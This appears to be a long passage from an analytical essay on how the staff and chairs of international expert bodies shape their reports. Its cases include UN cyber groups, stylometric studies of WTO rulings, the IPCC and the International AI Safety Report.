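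The supporters gave up almost nothing by making this concession. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the traditional guardian of international humanitarian law, considers it uncontroversial that the rules on the conduct of hostilities do not apply in peacetime. A drafter could have written the same sentence in 2017, and perhaps one did. Governments' willingness to accept it seems to have changed more than the drafters' skill. The American expert praised her colleagues' "political will" and thanked her Russian and Chinese counterparts by name.

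The closed setting may also have helped. Drafts of the first working group's report mentioned humanitarian law, but resistance from states including China and Russia kept it out of the version that all members adopted in March 2021 (Global Partners Digital, 2021). Two months later, China and Russia accepted a reference to it in a closed group of 25. They may have found it easier to concede in private, or they may have wanted the qualifying words, which the experts had more time to work out.

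Even then, the 2021 experts left open "how and when" the principles apply, and called for further study. They "noted again" an "inherent right" without naming it as self-defence. The section on law does not mention countermeasures.

### The 2025 report and the Global Mechanism

The second working group's final report shows what 193 governments can still agree on. Lewis finds little new in it but lists four results: states confirmed the eleven norms, confirmed that international law applies, made capacity-building central, and created a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, to continue the talks. The working group had also set up a directory of officials whom governments can contact in a cyber emergency, which UNIDIR's *Unpacking the UN OEWG on ICT in the Context of International Security* (2026) lists among the group's products.

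Negotiators cut a good deal from the report. Many delegations regretted the removal of a voluntary checklist for putting the norms into practice. According to Lawfare, Lewis considers the checklist a very low bar, since one item was to acknowledge receipt of a message, but a few states blocked it. Digital Watch reported that African and Arab delegations were disappointed when the second revision dropped a dedicated discussion of international law. Others wanted to add language on humanitarian law that many governments had already accepted at a recent Red Cross conference. Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) criticises the successive edits for removing both references to humanitarian law and language from earlier agreements.

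According to Digital Watch, the European Union complained during the last session that the draft gave too much weight to proposals that lacked consensus and too little to the existing framework, while Russia and some allies pressed for binding obligations. Complaints from both sides suggest that neither controlled the draft, though they do not prove it was fair. The United States joined the consensus and then dissociated itself from some paragraphs.

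The Global Mechanism has no end date, is open to every member state, and decides by consensus. It will hold a plenary meeting every year and has two thematic groups, on capacity-building and on specific cyber security problems. Egriselda López of El Salvador chaired its first substantive plenary, held in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. Members adopted a two-year agenda without objection and spent part of one day on international law, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. UNIDIR drafted that summary with AI tools and then had people check it.

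Failure is less serious in a permanent body, because states can resume the argument the following year. Delegates no longer have to save the whole process in one night, but the chair also loses the threat that made Gafoor's package hard to refuse. Lewis reports a common worry that the mechanism will come to resemble the UN's committee on outer space, which he calls "famous for its inaction". Bean, in *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*, sees the agreement as a breakthrough, though he admits that states weakened meaningful language.

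### For and against vague wording

Lewis defends what diplomats call constructive ambiguity, which he describes in his handbook chapter as using phrases that all parties can accept and interpret later, and that give some idea of how states will behave. Governments want this ambiguity because they are reluctant to give up discretion over their own security. He cites a negotiator who avoided exact definitions to preserve his political masters' flexibility.

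The passage on international law partly supports Lewis. If the 2015 group had insisted on the words "humanitarian law", it would probably have failed, as its successor did. Instead it listed principles without using the term, which allowed the 2021 group to add the term to a text that governments had already accepted. Lewis thinks China is now more open to discussing the subject, and suggests that the Global Mechanism could build on the 2015 language.

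But the same passage shows how vague wording can mislead. A reader in 2015 could reasonably have concluded that twenty governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, had agreed to apply the law of war to cyber operations. The quarrel of 2017 showed that the agreement did not go that far. A state could not safely have relied on the text for protection, because others rejected that interpretation.

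The handbook's chapter on UN negotiations also argues that consensus gives "spoilers" a veto in practice, and that the real problem is now the lack of any way to make states comply, rather than a lack of rules. Clearer wording would not force a government to obey, but the government would find it harder to deny that a particular operation broke the rules.

Vague wording can also hide points on which rivals agree. Lewis writes that the major cyber powers wanted to limit discussion of espionage and offensive operations, and that some Western governments did not mind the deadlock over the law of war because it left them free to act. On his account, the reports were silent partly because rivals preferred it, and better drafting could not have changed that. Lewis would like the Global Mechanism to take up these subjects. He suggests a norm against planting malware in another state's infrastructure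 in peacetime for later use, but concedes that governments could argue over what "peacetime" means.

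## Finding out who shaped a text and limiting the drafters

To know whose views a report carries, a reader needs to know both who wrote the sentences and who decided what they would say. These may be different people. A member may insist on a stronger warning but leave the wording to the staff, and an official may only type up a minister's instructions. Most of the available evidence is about who did the writing, so it often reveals less about whose views the report carries than it seems to.

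### Names, drafts, papers and memories

The easiest step is to list everyone who worked on the text, with their titles, employers and dates. Most of this is usually in acknowledgements, staff lists and CVs. The list shows who had the chance, and perhaps a reason, to influence the report, but not whether they did. The International Telecommunication Union, for example, had an official on the internet governance group's staff but had little success in steering the group. Titles are also unreliable, as the conflicting descriptions of James Lewis's role in the UN cyber groups show.

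Comparing successive drafts shows when a claim was added, strengthened or removed, which narrows down who could have changed it. The Brundtland Commission's turn towards poverty, soon after Shridath Ramphal's attack on an earlier draft, is good evidence of a member's influence. But a drafter may leave out a phrase from the start because they expect a government such as China's to object, and the drafts then show no sign of that influence. Passages that never changed are also ambiguous, because the members may have agreed with them or may not have read them closely.

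The next step is to look for the report's passages in the background papers and in the comments that outsiders sent. If an unusual phrase, a figure or a mistake appears in both the report and one of these texts, that is strong evidence of copying, provided that the other text is older and the drafter had seen it. The €80 million that Ernesto Zedillo's commission wanted for the IAEA is an easy case, because a footnote gives the source. Ordinary phrases prove little, since two people who know the same field will often write similar sentences. Even when the drafters follow a comment, they may have already planned the change. Rejected comments also show which arguments the drafters saw and chose not to use.

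If nobody wrote down the reason for a change, the only way to learn it is to interview the people involved. It helps to question staff and members separately and to ask about one sentence at a time, since people who disagree about who wrote a report may still agree about who proposed a particular clause. But people forget, and many like to take credit, while many diplomats prefer to avoid it. Honest witnesses can also disagree, as two did about who decided in 2005 to write a short report on internet governance.

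The last step is to test the writing style statistically, which needs no cooperation from the people involved. The most thorough example comes from trade disputes.

### The staff of the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) settles disputes between governments over trade rules. Three panellists, mostly current or former trade diplomats who work part time, hear each case and issue a report. Either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, whose members served four-year terms. The United States put that body out of action in December 2019 by blocking appointments. Staff lawyers assisted both the panels and the Appellate Body.

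Joost Pauwelyn, a professor of international law in Geneva, and Krzysztof Pelc, a political scientist at McGill University, studied these lawyers in two 2022 articles. *Who Guards the "Guardians of the System"?* lists eight things that staff do. They propose panellists, approve adjudicators' claims for pay, help set the timetable, draft questions for the hearings, give economic and technical advice, take part in the private deliberations and draft the report. They also write an "issues paper", which sets out the facts, the arguments, the points to decide and the relevant past rulings. Adjudicators receive it before their first meeting to discuss the case, and the parties never see it. Although the issues paper is not binding, it gives staff strong control over the agenda.

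An average case lasts 454 days. An information note for panellists allows 34.5 days' work for a whole case, including three to five days for reviewing drafts, and does not mention writing any.

Governments had a reason for this arrangement. In 1981 a panel made such plain legal errors in a case about Spanish soybean oil that even Spain, which had won, was worried. Governments rejected the ruling and soon created a legal office, but kept diplomats as panellists. Pauwelyn and Pelc therefore see the staff as agents of the governments, who wanted someone to monitor the panellists. The office had three lawyers in the 1980s, and by 2018 the WTO's legal divisions had 90 permanent staff.

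### Testing the style of the rulings

Insiders had long said that staff wrote the WTO's rulings. Pauwelyn and Pelc tested this in *WTO Rulings and the Veil of Anonymity*, using cases from the WTO's first ten years, when it still published the names of the staff assigned to each one. They analyzed only the legal reasoning in each report, excluding the facts and the parties' arguments.

In one test, Pauwelyn and Pelc compared every report with every other using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of features (such as words) that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It is 0 for texts with nothing in common and 1 for texts with exactly the same features. Using 5,146 pairs of reports from different disputes, they tested whether two reports were more alike if the same panellist or the same staff member had worked on both. Both seemed to matter at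 first, with an effect about three times as large for staff. When they allowed for the subject of the dispute and the countries involved, only the staff effect remained.

The size of the effect is easier to see with numbers. In their last model, two otherwise unrelated reports with *n* staff members in common have an expected similarity of

1 / (1 + e^(3.122 − 0.402*n*))

This gives about 0.042 with no shared staff and 0.062 with one, a rise of nearly half from a very low base. The regression table has about twice as many observations as there are pairs, so each pair may appear twice. That could make the estimate look more precise than it is, but the staff effect is more than six times its standard error and would remain statistically significant after correcting for this.

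The other test compared the rulings with articles the candidates had published. Pauwelyn and Pelc collected at least two single-authored academic texts by each candidate, none about the dispute in question. They removed trade jargon and built a profile of each writer's habits from short strings of words and letters. A program then repeatedly checked whose profile was closest to the ruling and gave each candidate a score between 0 and 1. Scores in a middle zone counted as undecided.

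They had enough material for 23 disputes and ran four versions of the test, with strings of one word, two words, three characters and four characters. Of 69 definite results, 62 pointed to a member of staff and 7 to a panellist. (They write of 69 panel reports, but with 23 disputes these must be the pooled results of the four versions.)

To check for false positives, they also tested people against rulings on cases those people had not worked on. The program wrongly named an author in 1.4 per cent of 1,248 such tests. Half of the errors involved one staff member, Petros Mavroidis, who had contributed to the WTO's guide to its own case law. His phrases may have reached rulings he had not worked on, so a matching phrase alone does not prove who wrote a text.

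The test identifies the most likely author but does not measure how much that person wrote. It also covers only disputes in which both the panel's chair and the lead staff lawyer had published academic work. Chairs who publish are probably more likely than other chairs to write their own rulings, so this selection may understate the staff's share.

### Writing and deciding

Kuijper (2019), a former director of the WTO's legal division, replied to an early version of the research in *Some Remarks on “Who writes the Rulings of the World Trade Organization?”*. He said that people already knew staff wrote much of the text, and that civil servants also anonymously assist the highest courts of many European countries. In his view, the real problem is that the adjudicators are part-time and badly paid. He argued that curbing the staff would punish them for being "too good".

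Marceau and Venkataraman (2022), in *Unmasking the Phantom of the Opera*, add that staff must carry out a panel's instructions even when they disagree with them. Panellists contribute to the staff's performance reviews, and the parties take part in every step of choosing a panel. Marceau has worked in the secretariat, so she knows the practice well but has an interest in defending it.

*Are the Fingerprints of WTO Staff on Panel Rulings a Problem?*, a reply in the journal that published the style tests, makes the objection that matters most for commissions. It argues that the tests cannot reveal whose ideas a ruling contains, or what staff and adjudicators said to each other, because style is not substance. Pauwelyn and Pelc accept that adjudicators may give instructions and must approve the result. But they answer that in law the choice of words is often part of the decision, because later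 panels will rely on the reasoning as well as the verdict. Russia made a similar argument in 2015, when it tried to annul a $50 billion arbitration award. It used a language expert's analysis to argue that an assistant had written large parts of the award, and that the arbitrators had therefore failed to do their job.

The tests give convincing evidence of who wrote most of the rulings, but they don't show whether other staff would have written different ones. According to Thomas (2022), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Joost Pauwelyn and Krzysztof Pelc*, the legal scholar Guy Fiti Sinclair noted that nobody had yet established whether the staff's influence gave trade law any ideological slant. For someone who wants to know whose views a text carries, that question matters more than who wrote it.

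Like WTO panels, commissions have busy part-time members and full-time staff. A commission's drafters have more scope, though, because a commission decides very little except wording, whereas WTO panellists can decide which side wins and leave the writing to others. The WTO's lawyers, however, know decades of case law and stay for years while panellists come and go. A commission's staff usually arrive and leave with its members.

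Style tests would also work less well on a commission's report. They need samples that each candidate certainly wrote, and a speechwriter may have written a former prime minister's articles. UN cyber reports are short and full of sentences from earlier reports, so a test might identify the drafter of the 2013 text as the author of the 2021 one. Writers can disguise their style, and the 2022 blog post *How Will Authors React if Software Can Identify Authorship of WTO Dispute Rulings?* raises the possibility that WTO officials will do this now that they know about the software. Drafting with AI tools could also obscure a writer's style unintentionally.

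### Authors, staff and governments at the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a better comparison for scientific assessment panels. Teams of scientists write several drafts of each report, which outside experts and governments review. Review editors check that the authors have properly considered every substantial comment, and the panel publishes the drafts, comments and replies after the report is finished. Governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, with authors present to keep it consistent with the chapters. Governments also accept the chapters, but without debating each sentence.

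More than 800 authors and review editors from 85 countries worked for six years on the assessment completed in 2014, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 October* (2014). About 450 people attended the final session in Copenhagen, where governments approved the summary of the concluding Synthesis Report line by line and adopted the longer text section by section.

In *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making*, De Pryck (2021) used ethnographic methods to study that summary. She found that the consensus came from layers of compromise negotiated at different stages of the assessment. It applied to the document as a whole and not to individual statements, because authors and governments both wanted to see their own perspectives in it. Line-by-line approval therefore does not mean that everyone believes every line. And because the compromises were made at different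 stages, comparing the last draft with the approved text would reveal only the final layer of bargaining.

Approval also has benefits. De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval* that it makes governments active participants and gives them a sense that the content is theirs. A government that has argued over a sentence for hours will find it harder to dismiss later. One drawback is the effect on the language. De Pryck found that the 2014 summary mixed scientific and diplomatic rhetoric in a way that tended to present climate change as a nonpolitical problem, detached from its context.

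Staff are easy to overlook. Technical support units, small teams that serve the chairs of the panel's working groups, do much of the organising. In *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority*, Hannah Hughes, who studies how the panel writes its reports, describes an interview with a member of one such unit. The woman had scheduled the work, helped to run meetings and supported the chair. She was also a climate scientist who had helped to write the technical summary, and she spoke of "making sure the science is ok". Classifying her as only an author or only staff would miss part of her role.

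In *Actors, activities, and forms of authority in the IPCC*, Hughes distinguishes the governments, the bureau, the support units, the secretariat and the authors, and asks which of them have power over the writing and on what basis. The IPCC's secretariat is separate from its support units, so a researcher who looked only at "the secretariat" could miss staff who were closely involved with the text. In *Concluding on the meaning and implications of writing climate change*, Hughes also finds that scientific conventions and measures of authority order the relations between authors. Staff with a research record can therefore probably question a sentence in a way that administrators could not.

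### When staff matter most

Research on international bureaucracies suggests where to look for staff influence, but the most direct comparisons are between courts. In her survey of six replies to Pauwelyn and Pelc, Thomas describes one in which Olabisi Akinkugbe and Morris Odeh found that staff at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights have limited influence. The staff do not control the judges' appointments or pay, they work with judges individually, and they know no more law than the judges do. Pablo González Domínguez reported similar limits at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, but noted that its judges are part-time and its staff full-time, which might eventually produce some of the WTO's imbalance.

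Pauwelyn and Pelc also found that staff seemed to write more in disputes with wider consequences. The staff's authorship scores were higher where an outside government declared an interest in the trading system as a whole (a correlation of 0.40), where the complaint contained many legal claims (0.32) and where many other governments joined in (0.26). The sample is small, and Pauwelyn and Pelc do not claim to have found the cause.

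On these measures, commission staff should have a good deal of influence, because the members are part-time, the subjects are technical and wide-ranging, and the staff usually serve the whole group rather than individual members. The main restraint on staff influence is that the members are often senior people with their own views.

This kind of influence is not necessarily an abuse. Claussen, in *Old & New Dispute Secretariats*, asks what secretariats are for, and Thomas reports her suggestion that their founders may have wanted them to work this way. Marceau and Venkataraman have good evidence for that view. When the WTO was short of lawyers, its secretariat recommended that several disputes go ahead without staff, but the governments preferred to wait each time.

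### What safeguards achieve and cost

Publishing drafts and comments lets outsiders catch mistakes in time to correct them. The internet governance group's critics liked its second round of papers much better than its first, although the staff had also given the authors clearer instructions in between. The main drawback is a loss of candour. Pauwelyn and Pelc cite research suggesting that negotiators posture when outsiders are watching. The IPCC reduces this problem by releasing the drafts and comments afterwards, which helps historians and critics but comes too late to change the report. Readers learn much less when a commission publishes only the names of the commenters, as the military AI commission did, because they cannot see what anyone asked for.

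Without review editors, drafters judge the objections to their own work, which is an obvious weakness. It is hard to tell how much difference review editors make, because the IPCC also uses several rounds of review, published replies and government approval. They can check how authors answered the comments they received, but they can't make up for objections that nobody raised. The job also takes expertise and time. A commission with eighteen months could perhaps have one or two outsiders check its answers to the main objections.

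Recorded dissent shows readers directly where a member disagreed, as in the IAEA commission's report. The WTO allows dissents but keeps them anonymous, to protect adjudicators from angry governments. Pauwelyn and Pelc applied their style test to a 2019 dissent that favoured the United States in a dispute with China. Four of the five versions of the test pointed firmly to Thomas Graham, the American among the three Appellate Body members on the case. The fifth also ranked him first but was inconclusive.

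Reappointment to the Appellate Body required every government's consent, so a member whose position was known risked losing the job for dissenting, or for not dissenting when a powerful government wanted a dissent. Most commissioners do not face reappointment, so they should risk less by signing a dissent, unless they are serving officials. A norm against dissent also has a drawback. Pauwelyn and Pelc argue that adjudicators who must agree turn to the staff for a solution that all of them can accept, which increases the staff's influence. Nitin Desai's paper for the Brundtland Commission fits this pattern well.

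Disclosing the names of staff takes little effort and helps researchers. At the WTO, Pauwelyn and Pelc could run their main tests only on the period when the names were public. Marceau and Venkataraman, who disagree with them on most points, also think that publishing the names again would help. Disclosure does not stop anyone from influencing a text, and it makes the staff easier to lobby or blame. Funding lists have a similar limit. ICANN's donation to the internet governance group is on record, but it came too late to explain the broad scope that suited ICANN.

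Members can control the drafting directly. After the Appellate Body stopped working, some governments created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its arbitrators borrow staff from WTO divisions that do not normally advise panels. On the substance of their work, these staff answer "only to appeal arbitrators". Pauwelyn (2023), in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*, reports that the first appeal, about Colombian duties on frozen fries, took 74 days, compared with an average of 360 days for the last twenty appeals to the Appellate Body. The award was 39 pages long, compared with an average of 112 pages for the Appellate Body's last ten reports.

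These impressive figures come from one case. The arbitrators also set word limits, discouraged appeals about facts and held a conference before the hearing to narrow the issues, and any of these could explain the speed. Pauwelyn was one of the three arbitrators, as he discloses in *The MPIA* (2023), the blog version of his article. Readers also can't tell whose views an award contains from its being short and quick. The case does show that staff can work for a tribunal without their usual superiors supervising the substance.

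A commission could adopt the same rule for seconded drafters, who would answer to the chair for the content while their employers kept paying them. The drafters of the UN's AI panel, by contrast, report to more than one authority. The rule takes up members' time, because someone has to instruct the staff and read what they produce. A member with three days to review a long draft will probably accept most of it, whoever the staff report to. Kuijper proposed that the WTO pay adjudicators properly and appoint the appeal members full time. The military AI commission did something comparable on a small scale when it formed a drafting committee of five members.

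## Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. Its founders modelled it on the IPCC but left out the step in which governments approve a summary line by line. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio alone makes the final decisions on the text.

The project began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries there agreed to support a shared assessment of the science, and the British government commissioned Bengio to chair it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) was an interim edition, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) was the first full one. In the first of two short updates that autumn, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote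 that the field moves too quickly for a single yearly publication. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026.

### Who does what

| Role | In the 2026 edition | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yoshua Bengio | Decides on scope, writers and wording |
| Advisers to the chair | Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann | Planning until July 2025, then consultants |
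| Lead writers | Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl | Lead the writing team |
| Chapter leads and core writers | 7 people | Lead or write the chapters |
| Other writers | 24 people | Contribute to particular sections |
| Senior advisers | 24 researchers | Review the combined draft |
| Expert advisory panel | Nominees of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Review the combined draft |
| Outside reviewers | 30 civil society groups, 18 companies and about 70 individuals | Comment on drafts |
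| Secretariat | 9 people at the UK AI Security Institute and 5 at Mila | Administration, and edits after the panel's comments |

The chair's powers come from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures. It gives him final authority over the report's scope, writers and content, including the wording. These rules covered only the first report and were supposed to be updated before the next. The UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024) still carried the 2024 version in July 2025, when the 2026 edition was already in preparation, so the 2024 rules probably still applied.

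The secretariat is split between the sponsor's employees at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the British government, and the chair's colleagues at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. A press release from the Office of the Chair describes AISI's job as "operational support", the same phrase that the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies used for its cyber secretariat.

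Under the rules, the staff do more than that. They advise the chair on whom to appoint as writers and how to make the text suitable for policymakers. They also collect the panel's comments and coordinate the resulting edits, so a foreign government's objection reaches the writers through the secretariat. AISI's page on the interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, describes the report as "coordinated by AISI", which is closer to the staff's role under the rules.

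### From outline to publication

Bias had its own section in 2024 and 2025 but has none in 2026. Privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the global divide in AI research also lost their sections. Seven of the original thirteen risks remain, and one new section covers risks to human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues explain that, after "extensive consultation", they limited the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They don't name the people they consulted.

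Privitera and Mindermann probably had a large part in that decision. They led the work on the 2025 edition, they advised Bengio during the planning phase, and the October update lists them as "interim leads" for 2026. The panel may also have influenced the decision, since Bengio thanked it in 2024 for "initially shaping the report's scope".

The best description of how the report is written comes from a job advertisement for the interim edition, Mila's *Call for applications*. It offered one or two weeks of full-time work in March 2024 to people who had a doctorate or had nearly finished one. Each would draft between one and ten pages, revise them after comments from the panel and others, and check them again once "central writers" had edited them. So specialists wrote the first draft, and a small central team had a large say in the final wording. More than thirty experts wrote different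 sections of the 2026 edition, Clare explained at a discussion recorded in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). The list of contributors does not match names to sections, so readers can't tell who wrote, for example, the section on loss of control.

Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. Bengio kept companies out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, although the panel that reviewed it included a Sony executive whom Japan had nominated. Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 edition and eighteen reviewed the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Five of the thirty civil society groups that reviewed the 2026 edition also employ one of the writers.

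The writers and Bengio adopt comments "where appropriate". The report names the reviewers but, unlike the IPCC, does not publish their comments. If panel members cannot agree, the chair decides, and anyone who still disagrees can have their objection printed.

Only one member's objections appear in the interim edition. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, found the tone "excessively negative" and feared it would make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. He also called the lack of human rights assessments a significant omission. Neither of the full editions has a section for differing views, though the rules also allow them to be recorded in footnotes.

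The United States went further than Ireland. It still had a nominee on the panel in July 2025, according to the UK government's membership list, titled *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio has confirmed that the Americans commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition and then declined to back the final version. The report still came out, but in a UN cyber group the same refusal would have blocked it.

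The chair can also add his own text. The writing period for the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024, and soon afterwards OpenAI announced much better test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a chair's note on the results, including one on a test he had thought was out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the writers assessed the risks.

### How independent is it?

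Bengio wrote in both 2024 and 2025 that it was important to him that the British government had agreed to the scientists' "complete independence". In the 2026 edition, the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content and the panel gave "technical feedback only". The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a web page on the first full edition, makes the strongest claim, that there was "no industry or government influence over the content".

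That claim cannot be literally true, and the same page mentions valuable input from industry leaders. Of the 31 people on the panel in July 2025, 18 worked for governments, state agencies or intergovernmental organisations. Britain's nominee was the chief scientific adviser of the ministry that AISI belongs to. According to the acknowledgements, AISI also commented on the interim edition. Seoighe's remarks on tone were not really technical either.

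The claim is more believable if it means that no government could order a change. The rules support this reading, and Bengio printed Ireland's objection without giving way to it entirely. Nothing in the published record shows a British official dictating a sentence. But "jointly" slightly overstates the writers' authority, because the rules let Bengio decide if they disagree with him.

The Crown owns the copyright, but an open licence lets almost anyone reuse the text. Hosting the secretariat gives Britain more opportunity to influence the report than the copyright does. AISI is also a source of evidence on the subject. Clare cited its tests to show that safeguards were improving. At the start of 2025 its testers could get round a new model's safeguards within minutes, and a year later they needed seven to ten hours. AISI's tests may well be the best available, but its staff are in an awkward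 position if a reviewer criticises the tests.

Britain probably had its largest influence at the start, when it chose Bengio as chair. He had already warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, so the government knew what concerns he would bring. Britain has agreed with the other countries to keep providing the secretariat until they choose a long-term international host.

### Where the writers work

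The table below covers all 33 writers of the 2026 edition, including the lead writers, but not the chair or his advisers. It uses each writer's employer as listed in the report and the country of that employer's main office, which may differ from the writer's nationality.

| Employer | US | Canada | Britain | Rest of Europe | China | Not placed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 9 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
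| Research institute or public agency | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Think tank, non-profit or similar | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| None (independent) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 2 | 11 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 33 |

None of the writers works for a company that develops leading AI models or at an institution in Africa, Latin America or India, although people from all three regions are on the panel and can comment on the report. The mix is different among the nine leads and core writers, who probably wrote more than the others. Only three work at British or American institutions, and four work in continental Europe.

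Universities employed 17 of the 30 writers in 2025 and 14 of the 33 in 2026, while the number employed by think tanks and similar groups rose from 9 to 12. The change is small, and classifying a few borderline cases differently could make it smaller.

The count is a poor guide to what the writers think. Sayash Kapoor, a writer, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, are both at Princeton and are well-known sceptics about predictions of AI catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, another senior adviser, has warned of human extinction. All three would count as "university". Affiliations also don't show funding sources, and several non-profits may depend on the same foundation. A survey of the writers' views before they started work would be much more informative.

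### Too much catastrophe, or too little?

One criticism is that the report emphasises catastrophic risks over the harms that AI already causes. The best evidence for this is that the 2026 edition dropped the sections on bias, privacy and the environment but kept those on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The choice of writers followed this change in scope to some extent. Emma Strubell, who studies the energy use of AI, wrote for the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one, and two of the new writers are from Forethought, which studies how to prepare for extremely advanced AI. But the 2026 edition also has sections on scams, unreliable systems and effects on jobs, none of which is a catastrophic risk in the usual sense.

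Bengio and colleagues reply that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high. They also want to complement others' work, especially that of the UN's AI panel, which Bengio co-chairs. This is a reasonable division of labour, as long as policymakers read both. Seoighe asked in 2024 for more on human rights in future editions, but the 2026 edition largely leaves the subject to others.

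The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, acknowledged that the project had achieved a great deal in a short time, but objected to its narrow scope, limited set of stakeholders and short mandate. The mandate is now longer and the range of reviewers wider, but the scope is even narrower. Scott Singer, a Carnegie researcher, was one of the report's writers in 2026.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) objected to how the first full edition framed the problem. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, belongs to a school of engineering called system safety, which holds that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations that use a machine, so it cannot be built into an AI model alone. His best evidence came from the report, whose writers admitted that the available technical methods had serious limitations and offered no quantitative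 guarantees. They recognised the need for system safety in one chapter but left it out of the executive summary. He also complained that they did not explain how they chose which risks to list.

The 2026 edition partly meets the first objection. The chapter called "Technical approaches to risk management" in 2025 is now called "Risk management" and has sections on institutional problems and on making society more resilient. Dobbe was one of the informal reviewers, though the writers may have planned these changes before they heard from him. His complaint about the list of risks still applies, because readers now know why the scope is narrower but not how the team chose these eight risks.

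The opposite worry is that government review softens the warnings. Research on the IPCC partly supports this, since governments and authors there bargain over the text. Seoighe's complaint, if acted on, would also have made the interim edition milder. But there is less reason to worry about the AI report than about the IPCC, because its panel members can advise and dissent but cannot block a sentence. A chair who wants thirty governments to keep nominating people still has a reason to avoid offending them, and writers may tone down a claim before any official sees it. Without the drafts and comments, nobody outside the project can tell how often this happens.

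### A report without recommendations

The rules require the report to be neutral on policy and to make no recommendations. Bengio wrote in a blog post, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, that the interim edition made none "as requested", so the restriction was not only his own preference. The restriction presumably makes it easier for governments with widely differing AI laws to support the project, and it gives panel members less to argue about.

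The writers still have to make judgements that matter for policy, such as which risks get a section and how much weight to give a laboratory experiment. Bengio and colleagues organise the 2026 summary around an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait may leave society exposed. This is even-handed, but it presents the main question as one of timing. Someone who thinks the main problem is that a few companies have too much power would have started from a different question.

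The line between findings and advice is not always clear. Bengio and his colleagues made a mild policy recommendation in the conclusion of the interim edition, where they appealed to the precautionary principle to argue that the world urgently needed to agree on the risks and spend more on dealing with them. Readers may also take a finding as advice. The International Institute for Sustainable Development titled its summary of the 2026 edition *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and wrote that the report "recommends layering multiple approaches" to managing risk.

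## Staff of the UN advisory body and scientific panel on AI

The UN has set up two expert bodies on AI since 2023, and the same office has coordinated the staff of both. The first, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, recommended new institutions, including a scientific assessment panel. That panel is now the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

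### The advisory body

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened the advisory body for a year from October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from over 2,000 nominees, according to the United Nations. Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, co-chaired it.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN advisory body on AI, includes the body's terms of reference. These provided for 38 members and "a member Secretary", and for a small, donor-funded secretariat in the office of the Secretary-General's envoy on technology. The envoy, the former Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill, is listed as a member and was evidently the member secretary. The head of the staff could therefore take part in discussions of the text as a member.

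Eleven governments, the European Union, the organisation of French-speaking countries and the Omidyar Network Fund, a foundation created with technology money, supported the work.

The staff also gathered evidence. At the members' request, the envoy's office surveyed experts on the risks of AI in May 2024. It drew up the invitation list from its own and the members' contacts, and asked early respondents to suggest people from neglected regions. Of the 348 people who replied, half were from Western Europe and allied countries such as the United States. The office then surveyed experts on the benefits of AI from 9 to 21 August. The final report was due on 31 August, so this survey can hardly have influenced the recommendations.

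Members also consulted more than 500 experts in sessions on particular subjects and received over 250 written submissions. The list of consultations includes two trips by the envoy's office, one to China and one to Brussels and Paris. Most members may have heard about the conversations on those trips only second-hand.

It is less clear who wrote the final report. The members say it has "many authors". The political scientist Ian Bremmer and Marietje Schaake, formerly of the cyber commission, were co-rapporteurs and probably did much of the work. None of the seven annexes is a staff list, although the members thank "Secretariat personnel" for frank advice on what the UN could and could not do about AI. The members met three times in person and held more than a hundred online discussions, so they had time to shape the text. But the staff were best placed to turn all of that into about a hundred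 pages.

### An office for AI

The last of the body's seven recommendations was a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat. The office would report to the Secretary-General, advise him on AI, and support the proposed scientific panel and a policy dialogue between governments. The final report suggests tasks for the office's first year, including quarterly reports to member states, and mentions the advantage of existing funding and administrative arrangements. Someone who knew the Secretariat well probably contributed to this part.

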